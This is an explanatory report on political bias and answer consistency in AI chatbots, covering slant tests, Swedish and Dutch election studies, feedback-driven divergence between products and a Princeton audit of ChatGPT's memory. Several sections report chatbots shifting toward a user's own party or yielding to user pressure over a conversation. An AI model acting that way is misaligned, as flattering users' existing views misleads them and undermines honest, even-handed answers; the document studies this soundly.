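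In a June 2026 test for the *Washington Post*, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to six models with personalization turned off and a limit of 30 words per answer. He judged by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The questions came from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had put 30 questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the replies, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

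Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the shares for each company, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the model versions. The last column is the right-only share minus the left-only share.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Net slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | −77 |
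| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | −63 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | −47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | −43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | −7 |

Grok and Gemini have the same net slant, and Mediaite called them by far the most balanced of the six. Yet Grok gave a one-sided answer to 73% of the questions and Gemini to 7%. Gemini's net slant is near zero because most of its answers gave both sides, while Grok's left-leaning answers to some questions nearly cancelled its right-leaning answers to others.

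These are shares of questions, so they don't mean that 40% of Grok's users get left-leaning answers and 33% get right-leaning ones. On trans rights, for example, Grok argued only the right-leaning side, which matches the public position of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone had deliberately adjusted the model on that topic. A user who asks about trans rights gets only the right-leaning side, even if Grok gives left-leaning answers on other topics.

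Schaul also asked every question five times and found that the shares stayed about the same. This is some evidence that the slants belong to the questions and aren't random variation, although changes in opposite directions could also have left the shares about the same.

The test's format probably made the answers more one-sided than those most users would see. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It first removes the word limit, then the remaining style instructions, and finally keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

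| Left-only answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No style instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Live disputes only | 16% | 0% |

The last step excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, an idea few people in either party would support. OpenAI and Google also told the newspaper they could not reproduce its results.

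A stricter rescoring of the last set partly supports the original finding for GPT-5.5. About 73% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. An answer can therefore count as "both sides" and still favor one. The replication didn't include Grok, so it doesn't show whether Grok's opposite slants would persist with more realistic prompts.

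### What an average position in the middle can hide

A larger study before Sweden's September 2026 election has the same difficulty within single questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post. Each prompt had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and a version that called it a bad idea. Sending every version to six models took 148,302 requests, all in Swedish.

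Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from those that gave only arguments for the proposal to those that gave only arguments against it. The researchers scored the categories from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores for each model and proposal, leaving out refusals. They planned to check the sorting against human coders but had not finished this check when they published.

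For one proposal, that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, they report every count for Grok's replies to the neutral prompts:

| Text | Score | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Only for | +2 | 11 |
| Mostly for | +1 | 1 |
| Neutral or mixed | 0 | 25 |
| Mostly against | −1 | 17 |
| Only against | −2 | 20 |

Of the 74 texts, 31 gave only one side, and 11 of those argued for the proposal. The average doesn't show this. It is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46, which looks like mild opposition. A model that wrote 40 neutral texts and 34 mostly opposed ones would get the same average without ever leaving out the other side. Grok's texts varied even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 and sent each prompt once, so most of the variation probably comes from the writing task. A request for a speech could get a different stance than a request for a policy brief.

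Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero can mean either that the texts were neutral or that opposing texts cancelled out, and their other results help to distinguish the two. At least half of GPT's texts were neutral or mixed on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true of Grok on only nine proposals, while on 50 at least half of its texts gave only arguments in favour. The 50 proposals pointed in different political directions, so a model that tends to support whatever the prompt mentions could have a moderate political average.

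Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as usually near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok as the exception. On average, Grok was as far from the Social Democrats, who lead the left, as from the Moderates, who lead the right. Yet it scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It scored +1.92 on repealing the law on legal gender recognition, compared with their +0.79. A user who asks mainly about migration or gender therefore wouldn't find Grok in the middle.

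The comparison with parties has a weakness that affects the more neutral models. The researchers took the parties' positions from online voting guides, which record them as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would appear closest to whichever party chose the milder options most often. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no model reliably closer to one party than to another.

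### Voting advice that fails in both ways

In the cases so far, a company could at least claim a correct total. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found chatbots that gave neither a fair total nor good individual advice. It gave constructed voter profiles to four chatbots, asked which party to vote for, and compared the results with two established voting guides. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *Fact check*, identify the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and report that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

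The announcement *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that either the PVV, Geert Wilders's right-wing party, or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. The announcement and the news report together name 11 parties. If every party had equally many profiles, these two should together have come first in about 18% of cases at most.

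Forecasters also expected the two parties to win the most seats, but the profiles were not a sample of voters, so the recommendations had no reason to match the forecast. Popularity is also a poor reason to recommend a party to someone whose opinions match a different one. The chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB or the Christian Democratic CDA first, even when a profile matched the party's positions exactly. The authority's project manager told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had absorbed the votes in its part of the political spectrum.

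Correcting the total would not necessarily have helped these voters, because a chatbot could recommend each party in proportion to its support and still give every voter the wrong one. A voting guide can check which party's positions best match a voter's answers, even when the policies themselves are contested, such as whether immigration should rise. If every voter were matched correctly, the total would also be right.

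Later work suggests the problem extended beyond one election. In a Danish analysis described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), chatbots also tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice. NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* reports that the authority tested four chatbots again before the Dutch municipal elections and found that they overlooked local parties. Few people may rely on such advice so far. In a survey of 1,220 Dutch people described by de León, Votta and colleagues, one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI for voting advice.

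### Opposite slants in different products

The total can also match the population when each company's chatbot always argues for the same side. Suppose the public splits 60/40 between A and B, chatbot X always argues for A, chatbot Y always argues for B, and X answers 60% of the public's questions. The total then matches the public, but a person who uses one chatbot reads only one side. If people choose a chatbot for its price, about 52% of them read their own view, the same share as if each answer were drawn independently. If they choose it for its politics, the share can reach 100%.

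No company controls this total. If X's share of the questions grows to 75%, so does A's share of the replies, although neither chatbot has changed. People can at least use both products, which is easier than finding the other side of a stored stance lottery. But they have to know that the products differ and want to read the other side.

According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, chatbots are increasingly likely to split along ideological lines. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could happen without any company intending it. If Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the chatbots may diverge politically, which gives users more reason to choose by politics.

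The evidence that people sort themselves comes from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans tried four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap persisted when participants earned money for accurate answers, and 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of the same model on the preferences of simulated users. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions, and 50 simulated users each preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular one. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. The researchers then tested both copies on 160 new questions that strongly divide the parties.

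| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five runs. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats. In a separate test, the researchers left a whole subject, such as foreign policy, out of the training. The Qwen copies still differed on about 40% of questions about the missing subject, and in the expected direction. The difference carried over less consistently in the other two models.

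The total could be balanced even if most users read their own party's answer. Suppose the two copies have 500 users each, with 90% of one copy's users from one party and 90% of the other's from the opposing party. If each copy gives its majority party's answer to a question, the replies split 500/500, but 900 of the 1,000 users read their own party's answer. If each reply were drawn independently at even odds, about 500 users would.

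Törnberg and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the pressure on real chatbots in this experiment. The 90/10 audiences are far more divided than the users in the choice experiment, where the gap between the parties was 10 to 20 percentage points. The simulation also removes disagreement within each party. If 55% of Democrats choose one of two options, every simulated Democrat prefers it. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the difference between copies may also be due to chance, because the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on identical audiences for comparison.

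They used a simulation to study what happens when choice and training repeat. It has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). After each round, a model at position z whose users have an average position f moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz

η sets how strongly the model follows its users, and λ sets how strongly the company pulls it back to the centre. With a fixed audience whose average position is f, the model settles where the two effects balance, at ηf / (η + λ). In the simulation, a 90/10 audience has an average position of 0.32 to one side. With the main settings, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, its model would settle at about 0.27. A second model with the opposite audience would settle at about −0.27, so the average of the two models would stay at zero while the gap between them grew to 0.53. Raising λ to 0.05 would reduce the gap to 0.32.

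Small initial differences between models grew in the main simulation, and the models usually kept their left-to-right order. But the main settings assume that users are very sensitive to a chatbot's politics. With other values consistent with the experiments, the differences didn't grow, and nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences that the feedback created. The study therefore shows how the market could split, but not that it is splitting.

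A company with several models can weaken the mechanism by pooling feedback. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the two copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, on 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. Each figure comes from one run. To get the same effect, competing companies would need to coordinate and agree on whose preferences should define the common pool.

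### Different answers from the same model

One model can also satisfy both parties by answering them differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with the user's party stated in every example. They then asked the 160 new questions twice, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. Mistral changed its answer on 19% to 24% of the questions and Qwen on 3% to 4%, while GPT-OSS's results depended on the prompt format. Mistral's separately trained copies had differed the least and Qwen's the most, so adapting to individual users may partly replace drift between products. This is tentative because there was only one run per model.

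A model can adapt in this way without special training. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models in three countries and found that telling a model the user's ideology shifted its answers strongly and consistently. Ideology had a larger effect than any other personal detail in every model analysed.

If a chatbot gives equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans their own party's answer, its replies still split evenly, so the total doesn't reveal the tailoring. Neither the *Washington Post* nor the Swedish researchers would have detected it, because the *Post* turned personalization off and the researchers sent each prompt without a user's history. An auditor would have to ask the same question under different identities, or study chatbots that remember their users, as a Princeton field audit of ChatGPT's memory did.

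## Whether answers stay consistent

A chatbot that recommends a car ban to one user and argues against it with another may still give each of them a coherent conversation. Someone who calls it inconsistent could mean any of four things:

- it changes its stance during a conversation without a reason, such as a new argument from the user
- it gives the same user a different stance when she asks again in a new conversation
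- it gives different users different stances on the same question
- its answers to linked questions can't all be true, for example that a ban is fair, that it is good for trade, and that it isn't both

The table shows which kinds of consistency each policy would keep if a developer carried it out perfectly.

| Policy | Within a conversation | Same user asks again | Between users | Linked questions |
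|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can break |
| Lottery, new draw for every request | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Lottery, one stored draw per user and question | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Lottery, one whole survey respondent stored per user | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Multi-view answer | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept if its percentages fit together |
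| Personalization | Kept until the user's profile changes | Kept until the user's profile changes | Broken | Depends on the profile |
| Aggregate calibration alone | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Only the multi-view answer can keep all four, because it takes no stance. Aggregate calibration guarantees none of them because it sets only the overall distribution of answers.

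### Two requests and two stances

If the lottery makes a new 60/40 draw for every request, a user who asks twice gets opposite stances 48% of the time. When a share p of people hold one view and the rest hold another, the chance that the two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). This peaks at 50% when opinion is evenly divided and falls to 18% for a 90/10 split. With more than two views, the chance is one minus the sum of the squared shares, so the 25/40/35 mix of plans for the city centre would produce two different recommendations 65.5% of the time.

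The formula doesn't depend on who sends the requests, so two different users also get opposite stances 48% of the time. Storing each user's draw doesn't change that rate.

### Three linked questions

Contradictions between answers to linked questions are harder to prevent. Suppose a third of a city's residents think a car ban is both fair and good for trade, another third think it is fair but bad for trade, and the rest think it is good for trade but unfair. Then two thirds think the ban is fair and two thirds think it is good for trade, but only one third think it is both.

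A lottery that draws each answer separately, with exactly these probabilities, produces eight combinations.

| Is it fair? | Is it good for trade? | Is it both? | Users out of 27 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Coherent |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 | Contradiction |
| Yes | No | No | 4 | Coherent |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | Contradiction |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | Coherent |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Contradiction |
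| No | No | No | 2 | Coherent, but no resident thinks this |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Contradiction |

On average, 13 of every 27 users, or about 48%, get answers that contradict each other. (The match with the earlier 48% is a coincidence.) Only 12 of the 27 get a set of answers that some resident holds. Storing the draws doesn't help, because users with contradictory answers then keep them.

Giving the modal answer produces even more contradictions in this example. Most residents think the ban is fair, most think it is good for trade, and most deny that it is both. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer would therefore contradict itself with every user who asks all three questions. Majority opinions can contradict one another even when no individual's opinions do, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

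A multi-view answer can report all three majorities without contradiction because it describes residents' views without endorsing them. But the percentages must be compatible. If two thirds of residents accept each of the two claims, the share who accept both must lie between one third and two thirds. If a chatbot estimated this share separately and got 20%, the three percentages could not all be correct. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) concerns a simpler consistency check on simulated opinions, namely whether the probabilities for a claim and its denial sum to one.

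### Drawing a whole respondent

The contradictions disappear if the software draws one survey respondent, stores the choice and gives that person's answer to every question. In the example, a third of users get "yes" to all three questions, a third are told that the ban is fair but bad for trade, and a third are told that it is good for trade but unfair. The totals still match the population, and every user gets a set of answers that a real resident gave.

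A survey covers few of the questions that users ask, so a model would have to infer the rest from the respondent's known answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tells the model to act as a consistent respondent and work from the previous answers. In a check with 100 participants and half of their answers known, rewording this instruction made little difference. But simulated people tend to be too similar. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that their answers had only about 24% of the variance of real people's answers, so the choice of respondent matters less as the model fills in more of the answers.

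This coherence also has a drawback for the user, because it ties her to an arbitrary outlook that she didn't choose and can't escape by asking again. Suppose ten questions each split 60/40 along the same party line. With a separate stored draw for each question, the chance that a user reads the same party's view on all ten is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a whole respondent, the chance is 100%.

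A developer could draw a new respondent for each conversation. This would keep every conversation coherent but might give a returning user a whole new set of opinions. The developer could instead draw a respondent for each subject, so that a user might get one person's views on transport and another's on religion. This works only if the subjects are independent, but a car ban, for example, also raises questions about health, taxes and personal freedom.

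### What Moore and colleagues measured

Models without any lottery also fall short of the first row of the policy table. The best-known early test comes from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, who put more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics to models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They compared a model's answers in four ways:

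- across paraphrases of one question
- across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal
- between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese translations

The related questions are the most similar to the linked questions above, but they are less tightly connected, since someone can coherently think that euthanasia is wrong and that it should be legal. The other comparisons are relevant to whether users who word their questions differently or speak different languages get consistent answers. None of the four comparisons covers a long conversation.

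The score is zero when the answers don't change and about 0.46 when a model completely reverses its answer to a two-option question. Across related questions on American topics, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 0.19. The large models were generally at least as consistent as the 165 human participants, but they were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. People's consistency was similarly uneven, so a chatbot that copied a real respondent would copy that person's inconsistencies too.

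These scores compare probabilities, but users see only single answers. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 under every wording scores zero, which means perfect consistency, but two users who ask it will get opposite stances 48% of the time. A model that moves from 55/45 to 45/55 has changed its most probable answer but scores only about 0.04. Moore and colleagues had no probabilities for their human participants, so they counted each answer as all or nothing, and a person who wavered slightly could get the maximum inconsistency score. The comparison therefore probably makes models look too consistent relative to people. The scores may also overstate the consistency of base models, which came out as more consistent than their assistant versions, if base models' probabilities are less extreme.

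Other studies disagree about base models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used a set of short descriptions of people and situations and collected 200 responses to each. Models trained to follow instructions varied less than human respondents, while base models gave many invalid responses and were more brittle. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that some newer models, including DeepSeek's and one of Mistral's with reasoning turned on, aren't necessarily as consistent on questions about values as Moore and colleagues' findings suggest.

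### Newer evidence on stable stances

Most current models usually give the same answer when researchers repeat a prompt. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models each made the same judgments about persuasion three times. For seven of them, any two runs agreed on at least 86% of the judgments, and GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs 89.8% of the time. The exception, MiniMax-M2.5, did so only 58.5% of the time.

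Answers on a finer scale are less stable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare ten times each, with five or seven possible answers. The median share of the most common answer ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. If a model gives its most common answer 63% of the time, two requests will get different answers at least 47% of the time, although many of these differences may be between neighbouring points such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

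Wording affects answers more than repetition does. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which larger models were more consistent than small ones but were still affected by paraphrasing and the order of the answer options. For *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues. They asked each question directly, with an argument for the opposite side or for both sides, in reversed form, and in translation. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini's stance changed on five issues and that of the small Mistral-7B on 19.

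Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a good counterargument gives a model reason to reconsider. The effect of language is more troubling. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. All nine models sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked directly in English, but if this pattern holds, a Turkish user who asks in Turkish is more likely to be told that Turkey is right. The models tested are now old, and the newest was GPT-5.

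Unstable answers also affect how to interpret other political tests. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models about each post in seven formats, with five multiple-choice questions and two requests to write a reply or comment. They left out a model's response to a post if it supported the post in one format and opposed it in another. This is sensible if the aim is to find settled tendencies, but the resulting profile covers only the posts on which a model answers consistently, and a user may well ask about one of the others.

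Models' answers change most in long conversations. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users pressed models on a claim in 300 five-turn conversations, and a judging model classified every reply. The first and fifth replies received the same verdict in only 31.5% of the conversations. Typically, a model began by saying that it had no opinions and then moved towards the user's side. The judge recorded only which side each reply took, so the results don't show whether a model that changed its answer gave in to pressure or accepted a good argument.

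This is a problem for stance lotteries too, because they depend on the model keeping the stance the software draws. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) assigned models to support or oppose a topic, had them debate one another and measured their stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. A lottery built on one of the drifting models might start with a 60/40 split between two stances and end with most users getting answers somewhere between the two. That might be better for users, but it would differ from the policy the developer announced.

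### Separating chance from memory

Different users can get different answers because of chance, wording or what the chatbot knows about them. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted the same questions into their own accounts. When asked for five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the developers' programming interface, which has no memory of a user, but 35% of the time in users' accounts. This gap is too big to be chance, but the consumer products' hidden instructions and tools could have contributed to it. The paper describes no repeated requests within an account, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the variety came from personal history.

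For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used new ChatGPT accounts to discuss abortion, gun rights, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party, until the chatbot's memory had stored Democratic or Republican views. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican version's answers mentioned the economy and local matters more, while the Democratic version's mentioned democracy and global matters more. The study was small and qualitative, and some of the differences could be chance.

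Repeated requests solve this problem. Suppose an auditor asks the 60/40 question once in each user's account with memory on and once with memory off. If memory has no effect and the chatbot makes an independent 60/40 draw each time, the two replies disagree for 48% of users. Now suppose that with memory on, the chatbot always repeats the user's own opinion, while with memory off it still draws 60/40. The 60% of users who hold A then get B 40% of the time with memory off, and the 40% who hold B get A 60% of the time. The two replies disagree for 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of users, so the disagreement rate can't distinguish the two cases.

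A second request in each setting tells the two cases apart.

| What memory does | Memory on against memory off | Both with memory on | Both with memory off | Extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| Repeats the user's own view | 48% | 0% | 48% | 24 points |

The extra disagreement is the first percentage minus the average of the other two. It is zero on average if memory has no effect, no matter how random the chatbot's answers are.

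### The Princeton audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a study that Princeton University researchers ran with this design just before the American midterm elections. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

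The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and voting advice, such as which Senate candidate in Texas would suit a voter who cared most about living costs. Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

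Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did (p < 0.001). That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect was largest for questions about news. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05). The estimate of this shift depends less on the repeated requests, because random differences cancel out across many users.

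Both averages are small, but some users could still have seen large changes. If one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest stayed the same, the average would also be about 0.08. In one of the researchers' examples, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off and one that scored −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. An Ohio Republican who asked about prescription drug costs got answers that scored −1.5 and 0. Chance also affects single pairs like these, so they illustrate the finding but don't add to the evidence for it.

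Only two of 576 voting-advice answers made an explicit recommendation, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come mostly from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a note for Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) quotes two minor differences from the post: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. A user would be unlikely to notice any of this in her own account.

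The researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. The participants may differ from other users because they were willing to let an extension use their accounts. The ratings also came from models. The audit may also miss some personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

The CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users from the same states between November 11 and 14. The extra difference due to memory was 0.16 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The shift towards the user's party was 0.08 (p = 0.07), so chance alone would produce a shift this large about 7% of the time. The claim that memory changes the slant therefore looks well supported, but the evidence that it shifts the slant towards the user's own party is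 weaker.

A bigger change, unrelated to memory, appeared when the voting-advice questions were in the past tense, such as "Who should I have voted for?" ChatGPT then named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, half with memory on and half with it off. Most of the 34 favoured Democrats. ChatGPT had become less cautious with everyone, but the researchers can't tell whether this was because the election was over or because the tense had changed. Someone who asked in both weeks could have got a neutral comparison first and a name later, even with memory off throughout.

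### Identical answers or identical rules

Two users who get opposite stances from a lottery could each complain of unequal treatment. The developer could reply that the rule treated them identically, because each had a 60% chance of getting stance A.

Identical answers would be too much to ask for in general. A shopkeeper beside a tram stop and a nurse in a village without a bus should get different advice about how a car ban will affect them. Voting advice is similar. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, a news report on a Yale experiment with about 2,500 people in October 2026, says that ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of the conversations in which users had shared their political views, and Claude did so in 40%. If a chatbot compares everyone's views with the candidates' positions in the same way, a Democrat and a Republican can get different names and still be treated equally. (The experiment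 didn't test whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.)

But requiring a chatbot to apply the same rules to everybody isn't enough, because "tell each user what she already believes" is such a rule, and equal treatment is supposed to exclude it. A better requirement is that users' answers differ only because of facts relevant to their questions. What a voter cares about is relevant to which candidate suits her, but her party isn't relevant to what happened at a rally or how tariffs have affected the country. So it is a bad sign that memory changed ChatGPT's slant most on questions about news. The language effect that Alali and colleagues found also violates this requirement, since speaking Turkish doesn't change who has the better claim to an island.

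A stance lottery passes part of this test because no fact about the user affects the draw, which is an advantage over personalization. But the draw still depends on a random number that is irrelevant to the question, and the chatbot could usually give both users the same answer.

### What a stable character requires

People accept that a friend with a stable character will sometimes change her mind and won't have an opinion on everything. But if she supports a car ban in May and opposes it in June, they expect her to be able to say what changed. Under a lottery, the explanation would be that the software drew a different number. With a chatbot that adapts to its users' politics, it would be that this user seems to be a Republican. Neither explanation is a reason to think differently about the ban.

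It isn't obvious what should stay consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to a single conversation or to a persona the model adopts. The researchers let a model start reasoning, split it into separate copies and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one conversation from those of the model as a whole. If each conversation counts as a separate speaker, choosing an answer at random once per conversation gives every speaker a consistent view. But users see one product with one name, so a person who gets opposite recommendations from it on Monday and Tuesday will think they came from the same speaker.

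An assistant can have a stable character without taking sides if its standards stay the same. It can demand equally good evidence from both sides, describe each in terms that its supporters accept, and refuse the same requests no matter who asks. It can keep these standards even if a lottery picks which stance it presents in each conversation, provided that it presents that stance as one side's case and not as its own opinion.

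Memory makes the consistency requirement stricter. A chatbot that remembers a user's job and allergies from a conversation in March will seem evasive if it has forgotten that it argued for a ban in the same conversation. It would need to store its own answers along with the user's details, and explain any change in those answers.

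## What varying or balanced answers do to trust

A user who notices that a chatbot supported a car ban in May and opposed it in June may think less of it, follow its advice less often, or both. Researchers measure these reactions separately. They measure trust as a feeling by asking people to rate a system's competence or reliability. They usually measure reliance, which is what people do, as the share of cases in which someone's final answer matches the system's. Trust is warranted when people trust a system as much as it deserves, so that they rely on its correct answers more than on its wrong ones.

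People's ratings of their trust in a language model may not predict how often they agree with its replies. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 Americans either no video or one of three short videos about language models. People whose video described the models as tools rated their trust in the models' output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for people whose video described them as companions. Nine months later, the researchers repeated the videos with 604 new participants, who then used a model's replies to answer questions. The tool group agreed with 74% of the replies and the companion group with 77%, which was not a reliable difference. The comparison between trust ratings and agreement is rough because the two studies used different people.

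A contested question has no agreed correct answer against which to judge readers' reliance on a reply. Their trust can still be unwarranted, for example if they mistake one side's case for a settled conclusion. To test for this, researchers would have to ask readers what they think a reply represents, as well as whether they agree with it.

### Contradictions inside one reply

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues used difficult factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and replies from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the replies were correct, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving is possible and then that the authorities have banned it completely. Participants agreed with Theta's answer 85% of the time when the reply was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't. Whether the answer was correct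 made no reliable difference.

This effect on reliance is large, but it doesn't show that the trust was warranted. The researchers had made contradictory replies correct as often as consistent ones, so avoiding the contradictory ones didn't help people avoid errors. Outside the laboratory, contradiction may be a better sign of error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model write explanations for the correct and the wrong answers to 12 factual questions. Three explanations contradicted themselves, all of them for wrong answers.

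The 308 people who used these replies agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations and 69.7% of those that had inconsistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so some of the gap may be due to the three questions that contained them. They did randomly vary whether a reply included an explanation or links to sources.

| Content of the reply | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Difference in points |
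|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first two differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the changes between rows are more informative than the differences themselves. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as warranted trust requires. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

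A reply that argues for one side of a contested question is mostly explanation. If the same tendency applies here, good reasons will make people more willing to accept whichever side the reply takes, and a link to a survey will help only the minority who open it.

### Different replies to the same question

In these experiments, the contradiction was inside a single reply, whereas a stance lottery produces it between replies. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) studied something closer to that. Its passages were based on ChatGPT's output from 2023, so as a test of AI it is now mainly of historical interest, though people's reactions may have changed less than the models. Each of 252 participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

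When the AI's passages conflicted, participants rated its capacity lower and were less likely to switch to its answer, though most still did. Among people whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 (95%) switched to it when all the passages agreed. When two passages gave one answer and a third gave another, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority answer.

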